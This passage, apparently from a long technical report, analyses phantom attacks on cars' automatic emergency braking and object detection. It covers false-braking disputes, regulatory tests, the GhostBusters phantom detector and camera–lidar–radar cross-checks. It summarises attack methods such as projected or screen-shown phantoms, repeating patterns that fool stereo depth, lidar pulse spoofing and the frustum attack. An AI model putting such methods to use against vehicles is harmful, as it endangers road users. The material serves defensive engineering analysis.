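The finding complicates one remedy for phantoms. If a carmaker made its software ignore detections with a confidence below, say, 0.8, the software would reject some false objects but would also be more likely to lose track of a real police car with flashing lights. The team's own remedy, software called Caracetamol, avoids this trade-off by adding detections. It removes glare from a copy of each image and runs a specially trained second detector on that copy, while the original detector examines the unaltered image. Caracetamol raised the average confidence for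 cars by 0.20 with two of the detectors and ran at 30 to 50 frames a second. The team designed it to recover missed vehicles, so it does not protect against false ones.

### Disputes over false braking in Europe

The European cases in the press are individual incidents with much less data. Infostart, citing a Hungarian road-safety site, describes a car that braked to a standstill for no apparent reason as it approached a motorway tunnel. The car behind avoided a collision because its own AEB worked. False braking was the presumed cause, but the report contains no vehicle data to confirm it.

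OKDIARIO reports that the Dutch insurer DAS has begun handling claims in which false braking allegedly led to a rear-end collision. In one, a car braked sharply for a branch on the road and another vehicle hit it from behind. The branch was real, so the error was in assessing the danger it posed. A depth sensor might have confirmed the branch was there without preventing the braking.

Such a claim is difficult to prove because the driver of the braking car needs its electronic records to show that the system applied the brakes. According to OKDIARIO, manufacturers rarely release these records without a court order. In Spain the driver behind is usually held responsible for not keeping a safe distance, and so can end up paying for an error by the car in front.

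VERN, a Dutch association of professional drivers and entrepreneurs, has warned that sudden braking by mandatory assistance systems can increase the risk of accidents. According to Infostart, VERN argues that an experienced driver would often brake gently where the system brakes as hard as possible. VERN advises drivers to switch the systems off temporarily in risky traffic, such as when other vehicles cut in. This would prevent some false braking but also remove the protection when drivers are most likely to need it.

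### Whether an attack would leave a record

NHTSA does not mention deliberate deception in its summaries of the Tesla, Volkswagen and Daimler cases. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because complaints are a poor way to detect it. A driver whose car brakes for a split-second phantom would probably report seeing nothing ahead, as thousands of Tesla drivers did. An investigator who visits the road after a projector is turned off will find nothing there.

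A cluster of events at one place would be a better clue to an attack than a single complaint. Suppose a tampered billboard makes 20 cars brake in one evening, and one driver in 100 complains to NHTSA. The agency would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of receiving any complaint, and a less than 2% chance of receiving at least two, the minimum for a cluster. Even if a cluster appeared, a bridge that casts a shadow at the same time each day could produce a similar one.

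Carmakers are in a better position to notice. A company that collects data from its cars could look for places where many of them brake on a clear road, then check whether the timing matches the sun's position or a billboard's advertising schedule. It would also need the camera images from those few seconds to identify a phantom. The event data recorder that new European cars must carry helps little, because it stores values such as speed and braking around a crash, but not camera images.

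### What the emergency-braking rules test

The rules now require cars to brake for more kinds of objects. The EU has required AEB in all new passenger cars since 7 July 2024, and since July 2026 it must also recognise pedestrians and cyclists, according to Infostart. The pedestrian requirement matters for phantom attacks because a car that brakes only for other vehicles would ignore a projected person. OKDIARIO expects the faster and more sensitive systems required since July 2026 to increase false braking, but gives no figures.

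UN Regulation 152, the technical standard behind the European requirement, sets tests with a stationary car, a moving car, a crossing pedestrian and a crossing cyclist. For safety, the tests use solid dummies that imitate the real objects to both radar and cameras, so the two sensors give matching results. A car that relies on its camera alone can therefore pass as easily as one that checks the camera against radar, and the tests do not measure the inner validation gap. The regulation also requires makers to show, in ordinary traffic situations, that the system avoids braking when no collision is imminent.

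The US standard for passenger cars, which NHTSA adopted in 2024, includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, the object Daimler considered unrepresentative. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. Both tests take place at 80 km/h, and the system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking, about 2.5 metres per second squared.

Under that limit, a car could slow at just under 0.25 g for two seconds, losing about 11 mph, and still pass. Tesla drivers complained about speed losses in that range. The plate mainly tests the radar, and the parked cars mainly test whether the software predicts the car's path correctly. Neither test includes a flat, projected or displayed image of an object, and nor do the tests in Regulation 152.

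American carmakers were supposed to comply by 2029. In November 2026 NHTSA extended the deadline to 2031 because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", Land Line reports. A similar requirement for heavy trucks has stalled, and some truck drivers have described false braking caused by shadows in their comments to the agency. The extension gives NHTSA time to add a test with a flat image, but nothing in Land Line's account of the announcement suggests that the agency plans to.

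### Images that breach no computer

A phantom attacker doesn't need to enter the car's network or alter its software, so it is unclear who is responsible for preventing the attack. Tesla told Feldman and colleagues that "adversarial modifications to the environment are outside the scope of our bug bounty program". The company may still work on such problems, but it does not pay outside researchers to find them.

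UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. Its list of threats deals mainly with servers, communication channels, software updates, external connections and the vehicle's data and code. A picture beside the road fits none of these categories well, but carmakers must also assess other relevant risks, so an approval authority could reasonably ask about phantoms. ISO/SAE 21434 describes an engineering process for finding and treating cybersecurity risks. A carmaker could include phantoms in that analysis, but the standard does not prescribe a test with deceptive images.

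ISO 21448 fits the technical problem better. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function is inadequate for the situation, such as when a camera system mistakes a bus advertisement for a pedestrian. Deliberate attacks fall under cybersecurity standards instead, so the same picture can be subject to different rules depending on whether it was meant as an attack.

The division is awkward for engineers because the detector makes the same error in both cases. A carmaker that follows ISO 21448 thoroughly should discover that its cars brake for flat pictures, and correcting this would also protect the cars against some attackers. But its risk assessment under that standard would probably be based on how often such pictures occur by chance, so the cybersecurity analysis would have to account for someone producing them on purpose.

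## Checking an object with the camera alone

A camera doesn't measure distance, but its images may still contain evidence that an object is false, such as brickwork showing through a stop sign. GhostBusters, the Ben-Gurion group's phantom detector, relies entirely on such evidence. It could therefore work in a car that has only cameras, and it can check road signs, which radar can't read.

*Protecting Autonomous Cars from Phantom Attacks* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2023) places GhostBusters between the object detector and the software that decides how the car responds. The detector finds a sign as usual, and GhostBusters then classifies it as real or a phantom. To save computing power, a carmaker could limit the check to urgent cases, such as a person the car is about to hit.

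The group compared hundreds of phantoms with real objects and found seven features that might tell them apart: size, viewing angle, focus, context, surface, lighting and depth. GhostBusters uses the last four. The group's patent application, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), explains how the other three could help. For example, a projection is blurred wherever the surface lies outside the projector's focal range.

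### What each network receives

GhostBusters contains four small convolutional neural networks, a standard type of network for classifying images. Each receives a different version of the same scene.

| Network | Input | What might expose a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The area around the sign, with the sign blanked out | No post, or a place where signs don't stand |
| Surface | The sign itself, in full colour | Leaves or bricks showing through |
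| Light | The sign's brightness at each pixel | More light than painted metal would reflect |
| Depth | The movement of each point between two frames | A sign that moves exactly as its background does |

For the context network, the software crops about a ninth of the camera frame around the sign, shrinks it to 128 × 128 pixels and blanks out the central 45 × 45 pixels to remove the sign. A real sign and a phantom in the same place then produce the same image, so this network can only estimate whether a sign would make sense there.

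For the light network, the software replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with the largest of the three. A red pixel (200, 30, 40) and a white one (200, 200, 200) both become 200. That removes most of the colour and leaves the pattern of brightness.

The depth network uses optical flow, the movement of each point in the image from one frame to the next. When a car drives straight ahead, stationary points spread outwards from the point the car is heading towards, and near points move faster than far ones:

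shift = pixels from that point × distance driven / remaining distance

Suppose a sign stands 20 m ahead and appears 100 pixels from the point in the image that the car is driving toward. If the car drives 0.4 m between two frames, the sign shifts by 100 × 0.4 / 19.6, or about 2 pixels. A wall 40 m ahead, visible right beside the sign, shifts by 100 × 0.4 / 39.6, or about 1 pixel. A real sign moves about twice as far in the image as the wall behind it, while a sign projected onto the wall moves with the wall.

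The software converts the direction of each shift into a colour and its length into a brightness, scaled so that the largest shift in the picture is the brightest. The network therefore receives relative movement, not distances in metres. It gets no useful input when the car is still, and very little when the sign is almost straight ahead. At five pixels from the centre, the sign in the example would shift by only a tenth of a pixel.

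A fifth network, the combiner, makes the final decision. It takes the numbers from an inner layer of each of the other four networks and joins them into one list. It uses these numbers instead of the networks' "real" or "phantom" answers, which carry less detail. The whole system has about one million adjustable weights, compared with about 144 million in VGG19, a well-known image-recognition network.

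### Why the group used a committee

Nassi and colleagues use a "committee of experts", in which each network gets a restricted input so that the networks have to learn from other features as well as brightness. They expected a single network trained on real and phantom signs to rely mainly on brightness, because projected signs tend to be unusually bright. That network would do badly against a phantom of normal brightness, and an attacker would have only one feature to disguise.

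The four "expert" networks are not very accurate individually. In 90% of the samples, at least one network gave a different answer from the others. There are only two possible answers, so at least one network was wrong in each of those samples, and the average error rate of the four was at least 90% / 4 = 22.5%. If the committee does well, it's because the combiner has learned which network's evidence to rely on for each kind of image.

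### Data and results

The researchers filmed real signs with a dashboard camera while driving through city streets at night. They then filmed 40 types of phantom signs projected onto nine surfaces. An existing sign detector found and cropped the signs in both sets of video, producing 20,432 training images and 5,108 test images. The context network had its own set of 20,658 images, which showed either places where a real sign had stood or random stretches of road without one.

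The patent application adds that the test set included phantoms on surfaces absent from the training set, which makes the result more credible. But the phantoms all came from one area of the city, and from different recordings than the real signs, so the networks may have learned features of those streets or nights as well as of phantoms. Filming real signs on the same streets and nights would have reduced this risk.

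With the threshold set so that GhostBusters rejected no real sign in the test, it caught 99.4% of the phantoms. Nassi and colleagues give 97.6% for a single network under the same condition. The patent application gives 90.6% for the single network, and also reports the results for smaller committees:

| Networks used | Phantoms caught, with no real sign rejected |
|---|---|
| Context | 4.9% |
| Depth | 15.0% |
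| Surface | 79.6% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Light and depth | 98.5% |
| Surface and depth | 99.0% |
| Context, surface and light | 66.7% |
| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |

Nassi and colleagues conclude that each of the four features makes an important contribution. The table supports this for depth, but hardly for context. If half the test images were phantoms, the difference between 99.3% and 99.4% is two or three images. The surface and depth features alone come within about ten images of the full committee.

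The strangest result is that surface and light together caught 0% of phantoms, when the surface network alone caught 79.6%. This is probably because the measure allows no real sign to be rejected, so the threshold has to be above the highest score of any real sign. Suppose 2,553 real signs score below 0.2, one scores 0.999 because of an odd reflection, and every phantom scores 0.99. The detector would catch no phantoms at that threshold, even though it separates the two groups almost perfectly.

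A single unusual image can therefore ruin the result. The full committee's 99.4% carries the same risk, because a larger test might include a real sign that forces the threshold up. This sensitivity could also explain why the two documents give different figures for the single network, if the researchers retrained it in between.

The comparison with a single network isn't quite fair either. In the patent application, the alternative to the committee is a single network trained on an image cropped to the detected object. If the group tested such a network, the committee had information about the surroundings and movement that the single network lacked. Part of the committee's advantage would then come from these extra inputs, and a single network with the same inputs might have done nearly as well.

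Processing time looks like less of a problem. GhostBusters took an average of 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card, the Nvidia 2080 Ti. A car at 20 metres per second travels 2.4 cm in that time. The researchers processed the signs in batches of 500, which graphics cards handle efficiently, so a single sign might take longer. A car's computer also has to run other tasks. But even at ten times the average, the car would travel only 24 cm.

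### How much of the attack remains

Without a defence, phantoms fooled the seven sign detectors 81.2% to 99.7% of the time. Near the start of their article, Nassi and colleagues say GhostBusters reduced this rate to 0.01%, but they later give it as less than 1% on average.

The figure of less than 1% fits the other results much better than 0.01% does. GhostBusters misses 0.6% of phantoms, so an attack that fools the object detector 81.2% of the time should still succeed about 0.5% of the time (0.812 × 0.6%). The result is 0.6% for the most easily fooled detector. A rate of 0.01% would be one success in 10,000, but the test set contained only 5,108 images, so even one missed phantom would give a higher rate. The 0.01 may originally have been a proportion, equal to 1%, and the percent sign added later.

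### Testing the claim of no false alarms

According to the patent application, the researchers chose a threshold that gave a false positive rate of zero on the test set. Almost any detector can reach zero this way if it misses enough phantoms. It would be more useful to know how many real signs the same threshold would reject on other roads.

Suppose half of the 5,108 test images, 2,554, showed real signs. If the false positive rate were r, the chance of no false positives among them would be (1 − r)^2,554. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.12%, so with 95% confidence the rate is at most 0.12%, or 1.2 real signs rejected per thousand. The same limit applies when the threshold is set just above the highest score of any real test image, provided the images are independent. In that case, the expected rate is one in 2,555, or about 0.4 per thousand. If only a quarter of the images showed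 real signs, the upper limit would be 2.3 per thousand.

But video frames are not independent. A camera records the same sign repeatedly as the car approaches, and twenty nearly identical pictures provide little more evidence than one. The next table shows how quickly the upper limit rises and what it would mean for a car that passes ten stop signs a day.

| Test images per real sign | Different real signs | Upper limit, rejections per thousand signs | Stop signs rejected per year |
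|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,554 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 5 | 511 | 5.8 | 21 |
| 20 | 128 | 23 | 84 |

These are the highest rates that fit the result, not estimates of the detector's actual rates. But an earlier version had a rate in this range. *Phantom Menace*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this version, which used three networks, caught 97.6% of phantoms but labelled 2% of real objects as phantoms, or 20 per thousand.

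The test also covers only dashboard-camera footage of city streets at night. Snow on a sign, low sun or a sign fixed to a wall could each cause false alarms that can't be predicted from these images. For instance, a real sign on a wall appears to move exactly with the wall, just as a projection would.

If the car treats a real stop sign as a phantom, it drives into the junction without slowing unless the driver brakes. Even a driver who is watching could notice late if they have come to expect the car to stop. If the car obeys a phantom stop sign, it stops needlessly, which is usually less serious. Because real signs far outnumber phantoms, the detector could easily do more harm than good.

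A carmaker can lessen this problem by not letting the result alone decide whether the car ignores an object. In one version in the patent application, GhostBusters outputs a likelihood, which the car's decision software weighs with other information. The car could then adjust its response to a doubtful stop sign based on that likelihood instead of ignoring the sign.

### Attacks on the detector itself

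An attacker who knows about GhostBusters can try to deceive it as well as the object detector. Nassi and colleagues tested this with eight published attack methods. All were white-box attacks, in which the attacker uses the networks' weights to calculate changes to the image that make a correct answer wrong.

Under attack, the committee was more accurate than the individual networks by more than 50% on average. This is good evidence that the committee is harder to fool than its members, but the margin doesn't show how often attacks succeed. If single networks were right 40% of the time and the committee 90%, one attack in ten would still succeed against the committee.

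The researchers also argue that these attacks are harder in the physical world than on a computer. An attacker controls the light leaving the projector but not the surface it hits. The approaching car's headlights wash out details of the projection, and an uneven surface adds its own texture. To avoid that texture, the attacker has to find a smooth surface, and there are few of those where drivers expect a road sign.

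This argument is persuasive for trees and brick walls, but less so for a smooth, pale roadside panel, which adds no texture and may be a plausible place for a sign. The depth network should work well against projected cars and people, which have to look solid, but the researchers acknowledge that signs are an exception because real signs are flat too. For a sign projected on such a panel, most of the evidence would have to come from the sign's brightness.

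### Phantoms outside the test

The phantom that stopped the Tesla in the billboard test appeared on a television, whereas the phantoms used to train and test GhostBusters were projections. An image on a screen has no bricks or leaves showing through it, as a projection can. The attacker can also choose the sign's brightness, within the screen's limits. The surrounding advertisement might reveal the phantom, but the context network was trained on pictures of roads with and without signs, and it's unclear how it would respond to an advertisement. The reported 99.4% is therefore little evidence of how well GhostBusters would detect the attack for which the group is best known.

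Printed phantoms would be even harder to detect. *bAdvertisement* describes an attacker who breaks into a printing company's network and alters an advertisement before it goes to press. The printed phantom is ink on a flat surface, so it reflects light much as a painted sign does. It would probably pass the surface and light checks, and the depth check could at best show that the sign moves with the bus behind it. That leaves mainly the context network, which on its own caught 4.9% of the projected phantoms at the strictest threshold.

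The tests did not include pedestrians, although the patent application claims the method for pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights as well as signs. People vary in clothing, posture and position far more than signs do, so they would be harder for the surface and context networks to check. Wrongly rejecting a pedestrian is also far more serious than wrongly rejecting a sign. A carmaker would need a much larger test before relying on the method for pedestrians.

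Retraining the object detector on phantoms is another option, but it has similar limits. *PHANTOM* argues that training on examples of distorted road paintings cannot cover every geometry an attacker might use, and that practical constraints limit existing defences. That seems right for a defence that relies on having seen something similar before, but checks based on geometry depend less on examples.

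### Movement over a longer approach

GhostBusters measures movement between two frames, but the evidence grows as the car gets closer. Take the earlier example of a figure projected onto the road, with its feet 10 m from the camera and its head 20 m away. In the first frame, it covers the same rows of the image as a toddler 0.7 m tall who is standing 10 m away. The camera is 1.4 m above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. After the car has driven 4 m, the two look quite different:

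| Position below the horizon | At 10 m | After driving 4 m |
|---|---|---|
| Feet of either figure | 140 rows | 233 rows |
| Head of the standing toddler | 70 rows | 117 rows |
| Head of the projected figure | 70 rows | 88 rows |

A standing person's head gets closer as fast as the feet do. After the car has driven 4 m, the projected head is still 16 m away, so it has moved down the image much less. The difference is 29 rows. After only 0.4 m, it would have been about 1.5 rows, which noise or a bump in the road could hide.

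At 8 metres per second, collecting this evidence takes half a second and leaves the car 6 m from the figure's feet. Hard braking from that speed takes about 4 m, so the car could collect the evidence first and still stop in time. At twice the speed, braking would take 16 m, which is more than the 10 m the car started with. A real pedestrian may be walking, and a sloping road changes the numbers, so a carmaker would have to test the method before trusting it. The same kind of check might expose road paintings, which look right from only one viewpoint.

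If an object such as a stop sign suddenly disappears while its location remains in view, it was probably never there. Cars that keep signs in memory could delete such a sign. This would shorten the effect of a split-second phantom, although the car might already have started to brake. The software would have to distinguish a sign that has vanished from one hidden by a lorry or briefly missed by the detector.

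### Combining decisions from several frames

GhostBusters classifies one image at a time, so a carmaker also has to decide how to combine the results. A phantom shown for half a second appears in 12 images if the camera takes 24 a second. Suppose the car accepts a sign as soon as GhostBusters passes it in one image. If the errors are independent, the phantom succeeds 1 − 0.994¹² of the time, or about 7%. A projection that stays in view for 100 images would succeed 45% of the time. If the car instead required GhostBusters to pass the sign in at least half the images, a phantom would almost never succeed.

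Independence is doubtful here, as it was for the cars' sign memory. If GhostBusters gave the same answer for every image of the same phantom, the success rate would be 0.6% under either rule. Requiring half the images is therefore at least as safe in both cases. It also protects real signs against an isolated false alarm, but it adds a delay while the car collects the images.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers to trace how sensor errors spread through a car's software. In their scheme, an error must recur over several frames before it misleads the object tracker, but the tracker can then fill in frames where the error is absent. Deleting a phantom from most frames may therefore not be enough. Once GhostBusters has identified a phantom, the car also needs to remove its track.

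### Other single-camera checks

Some related methods test whether a detected object is consistent with its parts. In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues use pose estimation to locate an object's components, such as a person's limbs, and match them against the results of detection and tracking. This should help against a meaningless pattern that a detector labels as a person, but a good phantom pedestrian would probably pass because its head, arms and legs are in the right places.

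Other checks work against only one way of producing the false image. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) demonstrates an attack that projects light directly into the camera to create a false object through lens flare. Its countermeasure tests whether a flare overlaps the detected object. A picture on a road or billboard needs no flare, so this check would not detect it.

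Two 2024 papers that cite Nassi and colleagues' original study present further phantom detectors, PhaDe and DeGhost. PhyScout, also from 2024, checks whether sensor data are consistent in space and over time. A score for any of these could be compared with GhostBusters' 99.4% only if the detectors were tested on the same phantoms and the same real signs, because the result depends heavily on both.

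There is little evidence that cars use such checks. On their project page, Nassi and colleagues don't report that Tesla or Mobileye adopted GhostBusters. *Systems and Methods for Detecting Projection Attacks on Object Identification Systems* (2023), a separate patent application filed by others in July 2020, describes a vehicle that checks whether an object is a projected image and responds to it only if it is not. Its official classification includes methods for recovering depth from several images, which suggests that the check involves movement or viewpoint. The application is not evidence that any carmaker uses such a check in cars on the road. A car that strictly followed the application's rule would ignore any real object that the check mistook for a projection.

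## Checking the camera against other sensors

A projected pedestrian may pass every check on the camera image, but a sensor that measures distance can reveal that no solid object is there. The Tesla Model X had a radar and still braked for the projection. A second sensor therefore protects a car only if the software compares the two sensors' readings and has a sensible rule for when they conflict.

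### How a cross-check works

The software goes through five steps:

1. Bring both measurements to the same moment, allowing for how far the car and the object have moved in between.
2. Convert both to the same coordinates, using each sensor's position and angle on the car.
3. Predict what the second sensor should measure if the camera's object is real, and whether the object is within that sensor's range and view.
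4. Test whether the actual measurement is close enough to the prediction.
5. Confirm the object, reject it, or hold it while the car collects more data.

For distance, the test in step 4 could be

|camera distance − lidar distance| ≤ k × √(camera error² + lidar error²)

where the errors are the typical errors (standard deviations) of the two sensors and k sets how strict the test is.

Say the camera places a pedestrian 20 m ahead, with a typical error of 2 m. The lidar measured the distance 80 ms earlier as 21.5 m, with an error of 0.05 m. At 10 m/s the car has since driven 0.8 m, so the lidar distance is now 20.7 m. With k = 3, the tolerance is about 6 m. The two distances differ by 0.7 m, so the software confirms the pedestrian.

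A pedestrian projected onto the road gives a very different result. Suppose a lidar mounted 1.8 m above the road aims a pulse at the place where the pedestrian's chest should be, 1.2 m above the road and 20 m away. A real chest would stop the pulse there, but without one the pulse continues at the same downward angle and hits the road 60 m away. The distances now differ by 40 m.

An echo from 60 m shows that the pulse passed through the supposed pedestrian. This is much stronger evidence of a phantom than a missing echo, which could also mean that dark clothing absorbed the pulse. A cautious system would therefore reject an object only after the lidar received several echoes from behind it, and would keep the object if the lidar received nothing.

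A wider tolerance rejects fewer real objects but can accept more phantoms. If the errors follow a bell curve, the check rejects about 46 real objects in 1,000 at k = 2 and about 3 at k = 3. With a tolerance of 6 m, however, the software could take a lamp post 5 m behind a projected figure as confirmation that the figure is real, unless it also compares direction and size.

Distance makes the comparison harder. A lidar whose pulses are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically places about 85 points on a pedestrian at 20 m, but only about five at 80 m. Five points can be enough to detect an object, but are hardly enough to identify it as a person.

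### Errors in timing and alignment

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) reports that typical cameras take 10 to 30 images a second and typical lidars complete 10 to 20 scans a second. A lidar that takes 100 ms for a full turn measures some directions almost 100 ms before others. A car travelling at 20 m/s moves 2 m in 100 ms.

Longer delays can cause a detector to miss a real vehicle. Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in a recorded driving scene and ran BEVFusion, a detector that merges camera and lidar data. It put objects in the wrong places and missed a vehicle just 10 m ahead. This is a single demonstration, and one second is a long delay, but the survey cites attacks that delayed processing by more than eight seconds. A cross-check should therefore treat old data as missing, never as evidence that the road is empty.

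Poor alignment between the camera and lidar can make the software reject real objects. If a small collision turns the lidar by one degree, its points shift by about 17 pixels in the image of a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 20 m away is only 25 pixels wide in that image. The camera and lidar boxes would then have an intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.18, so software that requires 0.5 would not confirm the pedestrian.

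### Where a missing confirmation stays visible

In late fusion, a projected pedestrian appears in the camera's list of detections but not in the lidar's. The software can report this mismatch to the planner, which can then brake lightly while the car collects more data.

Early fusion produces no such pair of lists. In the design that Khan and Hasan describe, the software takes each lidar point and calculates which pixel of the camera image shows the same spot:

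pixels from the image centre = focal length × sideways distance / forward distance

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a lidar point 2 m to the right of the camera and 20 m ahead appears 100 pixels right of the image's centre. The software attaches the visual features there, such as a score for "pedestrian", to the lidar point. A single network then detects objects from the combined points.

If a pedestrian is projected onto the road, points on the asphalt would receive high pedestrian scores even though they all lie flat. The network might learn that such points do not form a person, but probably only if its training included similar cases. Even if the network lowers its confidence, the lower score doesn't let the planner distinguish a projection from, say, a real person half hidden by a parked car.

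Early fusion has an advantage with faint objects. A distant pedestrian might give a blurred image and five lidar points, which might be enough for a detection when merged but not separately. A carmaker could keep this benefit by running the merged detector alongside a camera-only and a lidar-only detector and comparing all three, though this takes more computing.

### Projections, screens and printed boards

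Different sensors reveal different things about a picture. The entries in this table follow from how each sensor works.

| Sensor | Picture projected on the road | Picture on a screen | Picture on a printed board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Flat road, no body | Upright flat panel | Upright flat panel |
| Radar | No echo from a body | Probably a strong echo from metal parts | Strong echo from metal, weak from plastic or wood |
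| Thermal camera | Road with almost no warm figure | Warm panel, usually without the picture | Panel near air temperature, though dark ink may warm in the sun |
| Stereo cameras | Surface that slopes away along the road | Upright flat panel | Upright flat panel |

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit. A projection that adds 500 lux of visible light delivers less than 2 watts per square metre, enough to warm asphalt by perhaps 0.2°C. A pedestrian at night is often 10°C warmer than the road. A thermal camera is therefore a promising check in the dark, when large projections work best. It would be less useful on a hot afternoon, when the road may be as warm as a person.

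An attacker may also be able to hide a real person from a thermal camera. Gupta and Passerone describe a QR-code-like pattern that deceived infrared pedestrian detectors in physical tests, and a patch that evaded both visible-light and infrared detectors.

Stereo cameras calculate distance from the shift between two images:

distance = focal length × camera spacing / shift

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) explains that this geometry avoids much of the uncertainty about size that affects a single camera. With cameras 0.3 m apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object at 10 m shifts by 30 pixels between the two images, and one at 20 m shifts by 15. A figure projected onto the road with its feet at 10 m and its head at 20 m would therefore shift by 30 pixels at the feet and 15 at the head, whereas a person standing at 10 m would shift by 30 pixels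 from head to foot, a difference the car can measure without moving.

Stereo cameras are much worse at telling a person from a life-size cardboard figure. At 20 m, the shift between the left and right images differs by only 0.2 pixels from the front to the back of a body 0.3 m deep. Lidar measures distance to within a few centimetres and might detect that depth if enough pulses hit the figure.

Depth data alone isn't enough to decide how the car should respond. The car should brake for a board standing in its lane, whatever picture is on it. For a board beside the road, lidar can show that a pictured pedestrian is fake, but it can't do the same for a pictured stop sign, because real stop signs are also flat.

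The strength of the lidar echo might help distinguish real traffic signs from false ones. Most real signs have a retroreflective coating, which sends light back towards its source, so they return unusually strong echoes. Screens and ordinary posters generally do not. A carmaker would have to test this check on dirty and worn signs before letting the car ignore signs with weak echoes. A false sign with the same coating would still pass the check.

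### False depth from stereo cameras

To measure the shift between two images, stereo software looks for the same detail in both. Repeating patterns can confuse it because one stripe looks like the next. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses the problem as

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

where C is the cost of matching the pixel at x with a shift of d, s is the spacing of the pattern in pixels, and n is any whole number. The software chooses the shift with the lowest cost, but here several shifts have almost the same cost.

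For example, with the cameras described above, a fence 20 m away has a shift of 15 pixels. If its bars are 5 pixels apart in the image, shifts of 10 and 20 pixels match almost as well, which would put the fence at 30 m or 15 m.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) exploited this weakness with simple repeating patterns. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made real obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. They also tested the attack on a second commercial camera, two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks, and a model that combines stereo with lidar.

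The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it appear closer than it was. Half a second of exposure was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. In simulation, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. At that speed, an obstacle 20 m away is 1.8 seconds ahead, but if it appears 12 m closer, the software calculates only 0.7 seconds.

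The vehicle in this test was real and only its measured distance was wrong, so it was not a phantom. An error in the other direction may be more dangerous when a system cross-checks its sensors. If the main camera correctly places a car 20 m ahead and the stereo system places it at 40 m, software that rejects unconfirmed objects could ignore a real car.

Some evidence suggests that a repeated pattern does not always fool stereo depth estimation. *DepthVanish* reports a test in which a simple repeated patch 7 m away gave an estimate of 7.1 m. Depth software often uses an object's surroundings as well as its surface, so the edges of a patch may reveal its true distance. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* also found that existing attack methods transferred poorly between stereo networks. The range of systems in *Illusion of Depth* suggests a more general weakness,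 but the 20 m and 12 m figures are the extremes for one camera.

Fences and other regular structures can cause the same error, so a carmaker has reason to fix it even if attacks are rare. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective. They propose using similarity scores to recognise when several matches are almost equally good and suppress the false depth. In a cross-check, the natural response would be to hold the object, since the stereo system has no reliable distance for it.

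Light can also make a stereo camera detect an obstacle that isn't there. In *DoubleStar* (2021), Zhou, Yan and colleagues used two light sources whose glare appeared differently in the left and right images. The software matched the wrong pair of bright spots and calculated a nearby obstacle. The attack worked on two commercial stereo cameras, a ZED and an Intel RealSense.

Stereo cameras are not a fully independent check on the main camera, because darkness, glare and fog affect both, and one projector may deceive both. Neural networks that estimate three-dimensional positions from ordinary camera images have a similar problem. Gupta and Passerone report that AdvRoad, a natural-looking road poster, made such networks detect objects that did not exist, including in physical tests.

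### False lidar and radar echoes

An attacker who wants a phantom to appear on lidar as well as on camera has to produce false echoes. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that can create false objects or remove real ones with laser pulses timed to imitate the lidar's own. Researchers have also disturbed lidars with electromagnetic interference.

Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable fingerprint, which makes the pulses harder to imitate. Stronger attacks may overcome these defences, according to the survey. The number of false points, the angle and the distance also limit an attacker. Creating a false object less than 5 m from a modern lidar remains difficult, because a real object at that range would return a dense, detailed set of points.

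A more distant false object, such as a vehicle, may still make the car brake if it appears to move. After the car tracks it over many frames, the prediction software may calculate that their paths will cross. The attacker then has to keep the deception going in every frame, without jumps.

A solid object blocks lidar pulses from reaching whatever is behind it, which leaves an empty region in the point cloud, like a shadow. If a car in the data is only a few false points, echoes from the road behind it will appear between them. Software can check for the shadow to test the lidar data before relying on them to confirm what the camera detected.

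Attackers can also deceive radar by transmitting signals that make objects seem to appear, move or disappear, or by using passive tags made of special materials. A transmitter becomes less effective with distance, and placing a false object in a chosen direction requires precise control. Radars that vary their frequency pattern at random are harder to imitate.

### Defeating fusion through one sensor

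Some attacks on fusion alter the data from only one sensor. Hallyburton and colleagues introduced the frustum attack, which alters the lidar data but keeps them consistent with what the camera detects. The rectangle drawn around a car in a camera image corresponds to a pyramid-shaped volume that extends away from the lens, called a frustum. Any lidar points inside this volume fall within the rectangle, whatever their distance. False points 15 m away can therefore match the image of a real car 30 m away.

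Gupta and Passerone report that Hallyburton and colleagues tested the attack on three lidar-only detectors and five models that combine camera and lidar. Among them, the five models used three different types of sensor fusion.

The distance test would catch some of these cases. A car 1.5 m tall and 30 m away fills 50 rows of the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. An object at 15 m that fills 50 rows would be only 0.75 m tall, too short for a car. Software that checks only whether the camera and lidar boxes overlap in the image would miss this contradiction.

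It is hard to say how common such weaknesses are. Zhang and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or localization, only four of which researchers had evaluated under sensor fusion. They also cite comparisons in which fusion made systems more robust to attacks on one sensor. Most published success rates are therefore of little use for judging a car with several sensors, and probably overestimate the danger to it.

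### Matching false data in two sensors

Khan and Hasan tested what happens when the camera and lidar data both contain the same false object. They took 400 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of recorded driving data, and inserted a phantom 20 to 40 m ahead of the car. Half the phantoms were cars and half were pedestrians. Each consisted of a patch in the camera image and a matching cluster of lidar points.

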